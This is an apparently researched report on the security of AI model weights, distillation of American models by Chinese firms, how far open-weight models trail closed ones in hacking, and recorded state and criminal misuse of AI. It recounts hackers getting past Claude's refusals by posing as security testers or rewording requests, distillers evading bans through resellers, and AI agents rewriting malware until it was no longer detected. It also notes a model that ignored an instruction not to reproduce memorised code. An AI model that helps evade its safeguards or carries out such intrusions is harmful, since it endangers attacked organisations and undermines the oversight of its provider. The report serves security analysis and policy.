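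Kimi K3's weights, at 4 bits each, take up 1.4 terabytes, or 11.2 trillion bits. A connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second would send them in about three hours, so a thief could finish overnight. At one megabit (a million bits) per second, the transfer would take about 130 days. The thief would have to stay hidden that whole time, and by the end the developer might have a better model.

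A limit on how much data can leave a data centre works no matter how the thief got in. If only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) recommends enforcing the limit in hardware, so that it holds even if the company fails to detect the theft. Anthropic already limits outgoing data, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

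Any limit on the data leaving the data centre has to allow for customers' answers. *Text compression can help secure model weights* estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day. That averages 93 megabits per second, so without compression the company could not set its overall limit any lower. A thief who took over all of that capacity could send out 1.4 terabytes in about a day and a half, but no customer would get an answer during that time, and OpenAI would surely notice. A more careful thief who used only 1% of the capacity would need 140 days.

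Developers can lower the limit by compressing answers before sending them, because text generally compresses better than weights do. If the text shrank to a tenth of its size, the limit could fall to a tenth as well. Thieves can also compress the weights if they accept some loss of quality, and making the file sixteen times smaller would cut the 130 days to about eight.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and would barely affect customers, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously harm customers. The arithmetic supports the first group as long as the model is much larger than the daily traffic and someone is watching for unusual activity. That support is weaker for a company with a small model and many users.

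A network limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building. A drive that holds 1.4 terabytes fits in a pocket, which is why the higher security levels include searches, guards and bans on personal devices. Research secrets are even harder to contain, because some are short enough to pass on in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who considered human spying the greatest threat to such secrets. The experts also judged that even amateurs could feasibly use several methods to obtain the secrets, mainly because employees and companies make mistakes.

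### What stronger security costs

Above SL3, much of the burden is lost time and convenience. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the number of people with access to the weights be cut to a few dozen at most, while others said this was neither feasible nor necessary. At SL5, engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network to diagnose an outage, even if customers had to wait. For the most sensitive research secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list bans on remote work, on-site living quarters and limits on travel. If only one company imposed such rules, it might lose researchers to its competitors.

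The company might also lose its lead. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where the top American companies are often only a few months apart. He put the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months. Theft could close that gap, but so could enough delays of this kind, and a delay hurts the company immediately.

The main argument for government rules is that developers have too little reason to pay for protection. If a foreign state stole a model and used it to break into hospitals or power companies, most of the harm would fall on people other than the developer. If every company had to meet the same standard, none would fall behind for being careful. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and that the government should require it. The argument against strict rules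 is that they could slow research, shut out small companies and weaken American developers against foreign ones.

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power and health care, and compared four options for securing AI. The strictest is a law that covers every developer of high-risk models, with inspections and penalties. They expect it to give the most protection, including against states, and to be the most expensive for the industry. The government could instead set security conditions for selling AI to federal agencies, but these would cover only companies that want federal contracts. An industry body could certify its members, though it would probably set weaker standards to encourage companies to join. Voluntary cooperation would be the cheapest option for companies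 but would give the least protection.

Companies also need help that only governments can give, including classified intelligence about how foreign services operate, government teams that test defences by attacking them, and background checks on staff. RAND thought that reaching SL5 would probably require such help. A developer could accept it without any new law, but it would have to let officials see a good deal of its internal systems.

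### Copying a model through its answers

These defences all protect the weights, but a rival can distil a model without obtaining them, by training its own model on the stronger one's answers. RAND counts distillation among its 38 methods, though it requires only the access any customer has, through the API or an ordinary subscription.

Limits on outgoing data don't stop someone from copying a model through its answers. Five billion tokens of answers would be roughly 20 gigabytes of text, about a seventieth of the size of Kimi K3's weights, and the provider sends answers out because it sells them.

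Distillation works best for abilities that show in the answers, such as writing code, using software tools or breaking a problem into steps. Copiers particularly want the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, because a model can learn more from a worked solution than from the result alone. But the copy learns little about subjects the copier did not ask about, and nothing from answers that the provider's safeguards blocked. Copying also takes enough chips to train a model, while someone who steals the weights needs only enough to run one.

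### The accusations against Chinese companies

In September 2026, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency), CISA (the US agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

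A CISA advisory says Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been on sale for only about ten weeks in all when the advisory came out, so the copying must have been quick. Z.AI, the maker of GLM-5.2, had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

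The companies allegedly got this access through resellers known as transfer stations, which hide where requests come from and get around the American providers' ban on customers in China. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and spread their requests across them, switching to another route whenever a provider blocked one. The agencies describe this as a breach of the providers' terms of use, and none of it involves breaking into a computer.

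Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with its models to Alibaba. This may overstate the copying, because some exchanges could be ordinary work. For example, the agencies say MiniMax also used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to develop its own software. Anthropic has also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek, in a threat report described in The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

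DeepSeek had not commented on earlier accusations of this kind when The Decoder covered them in 2025. Asianet Newsable's article on the advisory, *US agencies warn of China's 'industrial-scale' AI data extraction*, includes no reply from any of the six companies.

Some details of the advisory are hard to reconcile. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after the original R1 and V3. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then their dates are wrong. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model, so Moonshot could have downloaded and distilled it without deceiving anyone. These problems are a reason not to rely on every item in the advisory,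 but they do not refute the main accusation, which Anthropic's records support.

It is also debatable how much the Chinese companies owe to distillation. The agencies call it the core of the companies' development strategy, and they say DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that DeepSeek did say the figure excluded its earlier research and experiments. They credit the company's success at least partly to better algorithms, with distillation as one technique among several. A company that could only copy other models would struggle to turn ten weeks of answers into a model like Kimi K3.

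The accusations are also weak evidence that the Chinese government has not given these companies a stolen copy of a leading American model. If it had, they would have had much less reason to buy thousands of answers at a time through resellers. The government could still have a stolen model, since an intelligence service might well keep one to itself.

Providers can make distillation harder but probably cannot stop it. The agencies suggest looking for accounts that run nonstop or that reach their maximum usage as soon as they open. They also suggest giving suspected copiers worse answers or quietly passing their requests to a weaker model. A provider that does this will sometimes suspect an honest customer, who will then unknowingly pay for poor answers.

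### How copied ability reaches criminals

A state that steals weights has good reason to keep them secret, but Moonshot published Kimi K3's. If the agencies are right about how Moonshot trained the model, some of Fable 5's capabilities are now in a public file, where Anthropic's classifiers and account bans don't apply. Criminals who could never have broken into Anthropic or afforded a distillation campaign can download the result for free, and so can the intelligence services of countries too weak to steal Fable 5's weights.

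Distillation probably transfers less hacking ability than programming ability. Opus 4.8 answered the hacking requests that Fable 5's classifiers flagged, so Moonshot would have collected few of Fable 5's most dangerous answers. But finding a flaw in a program depends heavily on understanding code, and the agencies list software engineering among the skills that Moonshot copied. A model that gets better at programming is likely to get better at hacking too, even if its training data contains no attacks. Asianet Newsable reports that the agencies warn distillation could strengthen cyberattack capabilities that could be used against the United States and its allies.

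Outsiders cannot distil a model through an API if its developer never gives them access. But a state that stole the model's weights could use it to train other models, asking it anything as often as it liked, with no classifier to block the answers. If the state passed those answers to a domestic company that trains on them and publishes its own models' weights, criminals could gain much of the stolen model's ability even if the state never shared the stolen weights.

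## How far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking

Lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. If a company releases a closed model in February and an open-weight model matches it in June, the lag is four months. Testers usually count from the closed model's release because outsiders rarely know when a company first had it running internally.

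### Lag and the size of the gap

How much difference in ability a four-month lag represents depends on how much closed models improved in those months. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures progress by how long a human expert would need to do the hacking tasks that a model can finish with 80% reliability. In November 2025, it estimated that this time doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

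If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every D months, a closed model can handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as an open model that trails it by L months. The last column of the table uses an invented, faster pace for comparison.

| Lag | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 times as long | 1.8 times | 4 times |
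| 7 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 11 times |
| 10 months | 2.4 times | 4.4 times | 32 times |

The lag in months can therefore shrink while the gap in ability grows. An open model ten months behind when the frontier is advancing at the slowest pace is closer to it in ability than one four months behind at the fastest pace.

Progress sped up in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than the 4.7-month trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and judged Mythos Preview a major advance. Epoch estimated that it was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

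### What AISI found in July 2026

AISI published its first estimate of the lag in July 2026. It compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models from the preceding months.

One part of the study used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen needed a technical background but little security experience. Another 25 were suited to people with one to three years in the field, 19 to people with three to ten years, and 8 to people with more than ten. Each model got five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

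At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other part was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 computers in four sections. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stopped progressing, so it finished about level with Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months. In its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

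On the network test, DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed the best closed models by more than seven months, which is outside the new range. It did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

DeepSeek V4-Pro was far cheaper to run than the closed models. At the developers' list prices, a full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek cost 28 cents compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. The real costs may differ, because AISI ran the open models through other hosting companies.

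AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did not tune its setup to them. It gave the network results less weight because it had only a few such networks and could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The Last Ones also has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI warned that it could not predict from these results whether open models would repeat the jump of April 2026.

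The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. But it rated the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which makes the overall lag six months. CAISI had earlier put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind overall, while AISI put it five months behind on short hacking tasks. The lag in overall ability can therefore be a poor guide to the lag in hacking.

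### Kimi K3 and the problem of building exploits

A hacker who has found a flaw still needs an exploit, code that uses the flaw to do something the software's owner never intended. Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench tests how well AI models can write exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model gets credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses on the victim's computer.

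The British and American institutes ran this test on Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, shortly before the company published the weights. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the American models reached the last stage, where the attacker gains control, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and that Kimi K3 did not reach it on any.

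On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April, succeeding in six of ten attempts.

The lag therefore depends on the standard of success. Kimi K3 was about three months behind Mythos Preview in completing a single attack, but it had not yet matched Mythos Preview's reliability. An unreliable model can still help a patient attacker. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of working, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, though failures on a real network might alert the victim.

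The testers had switched off the American models' external safeguards, so ordinary customers could not have got the same help from them. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The Decoder suggests distillation could explain why Kimi K3 is weaker at hacking than at other work.

### Open-weight results since August

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The table compares recent open-weight models with closed ones. The first three rows are from eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The fourth is from tests by the security company Irregular, reported in The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers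 say*, and the last is from the testing company Vals, reported in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws (CyberGym) | GLM-5.3: 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | GLM-5.3: 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Building exploits in six hours (ExploitGym) | GLM-5.3: 130 tasks | Mythos 5: 247 tasks |
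| Long attack scenarios (Irregular) | GLM-5.3: 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, on a slightly different set |
| Goals reached in two simulated break-ins (Vals) | DeepSeek: 73% | GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, for vetted users: 81% |

GLM-5.3 is as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. It came close to Mythos Preview, though, which scored 57.2% on ExploitBench according to a social media post that Mediafax reproduces. If the two scores are comparable, an open model took four to five months to nearly match Mythos Preview's April jump, at least on this benchmark. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, also put GLM-5.3's lag at around four months.

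GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench when it came out in September, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Within weeks, GLM-5.3 went from 24 points behind the best closed model on this test to 46 points behind.

Astra is worse at exploiting unfamiliar flaws than that 100% suggests. It scored 39.0% on a new version of the test, built from flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Models may do better on older flaws partly because they saw the flaws or their fixes in training. GLM-5.3's scores may be inflated for a similar reason, because Irregular found that the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to.

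Anthropic ran its own comparison and found almost no gap. GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. This is hard to reconcile with the ExploitBench scores and suggests that the size of the gap depends heavily on which flaws the tester picks.

Open models tend to fall further behind in longer attacks. In the harder of Vals' two scenarios, the attacker had to break into one company and use it to reach another. OpenAI's model achieved 27 of the 31 goals and DeepSeek achieved 21, although DeepSeek did about as well or slightly better in some other parts of the test. A run cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model.

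On short tasks, open models sometimes outperform closed ones. The Israeli company A Security planted 14 flaws in each of several web applications and had seven models look for them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, and GLM-5.3 was the only model to find all of them at least once over three runs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. DeepSeek cost 81 cents per flaw, compared with $9.54 to $31.85 for the closed models. The test included no Anthropic models, and A Security's own software directed the work, so the results are better evidence about web flaws than about hacking in general.

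All these lags apply to an open model when it is new. If no better open model replaces it, its lag grows by a month every month. An attacker who relied on GLM-5.3 in December would have roughly the exploit-building ability that Mythos Preview had eight months earlier.

### The December 2026 network test

AISI spent five months building a harder network, called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with up-to-date login controls, encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that watches for attacks. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no route planted by its designers for the attacker to find. The model had to obtain the administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password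 that attackers can often use in its place) for the research department's systems.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Both Astra models designed experiments to test their ideas and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026), compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

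Several conditions made the test easier than a real break-in:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- An error in a router's settings let the models reach protected internal systems at once. They were supposed to break into outer machines first.
- No security staff were watching for intruders or responding to them.
- A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off, because it did not work well in the simulation.
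- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small and had no real users or cloud services.

The router error is the most serious of these, because breaking into a network is often a large part of the work. The test is good evidence that the Astra models can take over a fairly well-protected network from the inside, but much weaker evidence that they can break into one. It also doesn't show that they can avoid detection. Irregular found GPT-6 Astra hardly better at this than GPT-5.6 Sol (52% against 51%), and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* records no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

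But many real companies are less secure than Zero Energy. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, thinks it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

GLM-5.3 would very probably have failed on Zero Energy, since it is worse at building exploits than last summer's closed models, and one of those, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Haigh cites AISI's estimate that open models lag by 4 to 6 months, and predicts that open models will match GPT-6 Astra at hacking during 2027. Astra was released in September, so a lag of that length would end between January and March. This timing assumes that open developers can match Astra as quickly as they matched earlier models, and that Chinese companies don't remove hacking abilities before publishing their models.

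### What the price of a run means for attackers

At $168 a run, an amateur at RAND's $1,000 ceiling could afford about 6 runs, a professional working alone at the $10,000 ceiling about 60, and a criminal syndicate with $1 million about 6,000. At 15.4 hours each, 6,000 runs would take more than ten years one after another, but a syndicate that ran a hundred at a time would finish in under six weeks.

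Runs against real companies would succeed far less often than runs against Zero Energy. But if one in a hundred worked, the syndicate would still break into about 60 companies.

These are OpenAI's prices, and a criminal who paid them would also face OpenAI's safeguards. Someone with stolen weights would pay for computing instead. A run would cost about $37 if the stolen model were about the size of Kimi K3, ran as fast as Astra and served twenty agents from sixteen H200 chips rented for a total of $1,150 a day. An amateur could afford several attempts at either price. Lack of access to an unrestricted model would keep out more people than the price would.

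### How long a thief would stay ahead

If a state steals a model two months before its release, and open-weight models match it 4 to 7 months after release, the state has a better model than users of open weights for 6 to 9 months. The two months are an assumption, and the lead would be longer if the developer waited longer to release the model.

On AISI's 4.7-month trend, the stolen model could at first handle tasks 2.4 to 3.8 times as long as the best open model could. This advantage would shrink as better open models came out and would be gone by the end of the period, so a state would have to keep stealing newer models to stay ahead.

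A slow theft uses up part of the lead. If the developer limits outgoing data so tightly that copying the weights takes 130 days, a thief who starts two months before release has only about two to five months left to use the advantage.

### Whether open weights make limits on closed models pointless

Saxe argues that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, let attackers use a capable model without leaving records with a provider. Meanwhile, the limits on Mythos kept defenders from using the strongest model, even though Anthropic's staff could monitor it for misuse. Saxe would rather get the best models to defenders quickly, even if some attackers also get access.

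Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, also thinks efforts to keep dangerous models from attackers will eventually fail. He cites a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The man often gave only vague instructions, and he carelessly edited his CV on a server he was using for attacks. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request. Uren believes Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs on a user's own machine, could now do the same work.

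A hacking contest last summer supports their view. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai won it, using Z.AI's open models over three months to find flaws in the live networks of banks, airlines, government agencies and others. Tenzai's staff are experts, so the result is better evidence about skilled attackers than about amateurs.

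Open models may even give attackers more help than Fable 5.2, the best closed model on general sale, unless the attackers get past its safeguards. When Fable's classifiers flag a hacking request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% on ExploitBench, according to the post in Mediafax, and GLM-5.3, a free open model, scored 54.4%.

But Saxe's claim was too strong when he made it. He wrote that many people considered GLM-5.2 as good as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, or nearly so, at the coding work that hacking relies on. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 24%, well below Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5's 40.7%. Uren acknowledges that open models were weaker at finding and exploiting flaws, and limits his claim to "straightforward, workaday hacking". Criminals may also have been slower to switch than Saxe expected. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, published in September, notes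 that most documented criminal use still involved closed models. But private use of an open model may leave no record, whereas providers can see and report misuse of closed ones.

Saxe and Uren are right about ordinary break-ins, because the models of late 2025 were good enough for these and anyone can now download open-weight models that match them. For now, Saxe and Uren are wrong about building difficult exploits and taking over well-protected networks, where the newest closed models have pulled ahead. Limits on those closed models delay most attackers by several months, and stolen weights would let a state avoid this delay.

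How much the delay helps defenders depends on how they use it. The post in Mediafax describes a study of 13 large companies that got early access to Mythos Preview. They disclosed about 120% more flaws than 267 Chinese technology companies, but only about 40% more than 26 large companies from elsewhere. Anthropic chose the 13, so they may already have been unusually good at finding and disclosing flaws. Other companies benefit only if they install the fixes before attackers get a comparable model, and the NCSC now advises them to patch within hours.

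## What state and criminal hackers have been seen doing with AI

The published cases support the second premise, that most criminals cannot steal model weights and so depend on APIs and open-weight models. Where investigators could tell how criminals reached a model, they had used an ordinary account, a stolen key or a free download. But state hackers used the same routes, and nobody has publicly identified a stolen model in an attack.

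### A Chinese state group on a commercial product

The Chinese state group that attacked about thirty organisations in 2025 used Claude Code, which Anthropic sells to the public. Claude would normally refuse such work, so the hackers pretended to be security company employees testing defences. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), they got into a handful of their targets, including large technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September and spent the next ten days working out its extent and banning accounts.

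Anthropic estimates that people did 10% to 20% of the work. In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the plan. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on it. People account for 3% to 5% of the time in these examples. The overall estimate is higher, presumably because people also chose the targets and checked Claude's claims. The true human share was probably higher still, because Anthropic based its estimate on the speed and volume of requests and could not count anything the hackers did without Claude.

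In May 2025 Britain's NCSC predicted that only highly capable states would have the resources to build their own hacking models, and that everyone else would use off-the-shelf ones (ITPro, *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*). China is surely one of those states, yet this group used an off-the-shelf American model, which let an American company see its targets. The group may have had nothing better, or another part of the Chinese government may have had a better model and kept it for more important work.

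### A Russian espionage group and a criminal gang

Two cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) allow a more direct comparison between state and criminal hackers. Anthropic links the group it calls GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments consider part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group it calls GTG-50014 consists of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it.

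| | GTG-20006 (Russian espionage) | GTG-50014 (suspected ShinyHunters affiliates) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Intelligence, especially about Ukraine and military drones | Money from extortion and from selling stolen data and access |
| Targets | More than 20 chosen organisations, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies | Whoever had left a way in, including software providers, an airline and an energy company |
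| AI's share of the work | Some of the work at every stage, with people mainly refining the automated parts | Nearly all of the work in one large theft |
| Scale | Hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data | More than a terabyte from one company, and data on thousands of another company's customers |
| Result | Email from at least eight organisations, the development kit for a drone's vision system, and more than 300,000 national identity records | Millions of payment card records, login tokens for more than 40 companies, and access to tens of millions of airline passenger records |

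Both groups used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models that Anthropic sells to everyone, so the Russian group had no better access to Claude than the criminals did. Anthropic found no hacking with Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, though Fable 5 was on sale for only about two of those months.

They differed more in their goals. GTG-20006 spent several days taking apart the drone software it had stolen, to learn who supplied the parts and what the company planned to release next. It also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach particular guests, such as Ukrainian officials and drone makers. A gang looking for quick money would have little reason to do either.

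The criminals took whatever they could find. One searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. Another copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A gang member went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

They were also careless. The operator who searched the apps exposed the addresses and passwords of his own servers. He also ran a shop for stolen payment cards at a web address that imitated the French police. Another claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that he was also extorting.

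The Russian group still had tools that the criminals seem to have lacked, including its own malware for Windows and a way to break into iPhones. When a security product detected the group's malware, the group used AI agents to rewrite it until the product no longer detected it. Defenders used to gain time whenever they learned to recognise an attacker's tools, because the attacker had to build new ones. Anthropic thinks capable attackers can now, at least in theory, replace detected tools faster than defenders can respond.

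The table doesn't show which group AI helped more. Midnight Blizzard and ShinyHunters were both stealing large amounts of data before they had such models, and Anthropic has no data on what they would have achieved in 2026 without Claude. The victim counts are also hard to compare. Breaking into one software provider can expose the data of all its customers and so produce thousands of victims. Anthropic's count for GTG-20006 includes organisations that the group had only planned to attack or had scanned from outside.

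### Stolen and resold access

The ShinyHunters affiliates found AI keys on a victim's systems and used them for their own attacks. They used one key for about three weeks against other organisations, including a French retail chain.

A lone French-speaking activist worked this way for a month in the spring of 2026, using only stolen keys to attack European political parties, news organisations and think tanks. He took about 140,000 records from one campaign-management service, including some that listed people's political opinions. He paid nothing for his model and would probably rank at OC1 or OC2 on RAND's scale.

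Many criminals now steal keys only to sell them to brokers. The brokers supply resellers, who replace each key when it stops working. Chinese companies have also used resellers to collect answers for distillation. One group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers advertised cheap access to Claude but sent its customers' requests to a different model. It also stole the customers' Anthropic login details to sell to other resellers.

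Stolen keys weaken some safeguards more than others. Identity checks fail because the key belongs to a legitimate customer, and cancelling it cuts off the company it was stolen from. But monitoring still works because the attackers' requests go through the provider, which is how Anthropic could describe these cases.

A Russian-speaking criminal group stole one AI company's keys, then attacked about thirty more AI companies in roughly four days. Anthropic says the group's goal was access to an unreleased Claude model. The group tried more than a dozen ways to get it, and all of them failed. It had previously stolen data from hotel booking and financial companies, in one case seeking $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it.

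This is the most direct evidence for the second premise. The group was skilled, well motivated and already inside part of the AI industry, but it couldn't get permission to use an unreleased model, let alone copy its weights. However, this is only one group, and Anthropic can describe only the attempts it noticed.

### What 832 banned accounts had in common

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared each account's requests to Claude against ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques kept by the American research organisation MITRE. The median account had used Claude for 16 techniques. They write that five years earlier, that range might have pointed to a mature and well-funded operation.

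Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together how threatening the person seemed, how much Claude contributed, and how much damage the person did or could have done. The number of techniques had a correlation of only 0.27 with this score. The hackers' technical skill was part of the score, so they removed it before making the same comparison, and found a correlation of 0.28. Squaring these correlations shows that each factor accounts for only 7% to 8% of the variation.

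The Chinese state group of 2025, for example, received the maximum score of 100 but used 30 techniques, fewer than several accounts rated as low risk. Ranking the accounts by number of techniques would not have picked out the state group.

About 69% of the accounts used Claude to prepare tools, mostly malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. Their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain part of the rise, but they also saw more people of low or moderate skill using Claude during live break-ins.

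These results are weaker evidence about skill than they appear. The study counts the techniques that people asked Claude for, which may differ greatly from the techniques they knew. An expert with good tools might ask for help with far fewer techniques than a beginner would. The risk score measures how worrying the misuse looked to Anthropic, not whether an attack succeeded. Guru and colleagues also chose accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably left out the hackers who were best at hiding their activity.

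### Attacks with DeepSeek and other open models

In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike described a much larger campaign that relied mostly on a Chinese open-weight model. A Chinese espionage group it calls Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The targets included foreign ministries, telephone companies, and American defence and semiconductor firms. CrowdStrike had not seen the group use AI for break-ins before.

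The hackers used a free program called ARTEX, which connects a language model to hacking tools and divides an intrusion among several AI agents. ARTEX works with models from many companies, but Vapor Panda ran it mainly on DeepSeek, with a person giving instructions in Chinese at important points. ARTEX's developer withdrew the program in October because of its misuse, but iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that copies are still circulating, along with a paid version.

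It is unclear how many of the attacks worked. CrowdStrike confirmed that the hackers had been active inside nine organisations. It also told reporters that they had compromised about 140, or 70% of the targets, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), but that figure includes cases where CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the hackers got in. The speed of the attacks is clearer. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said a person usually types up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

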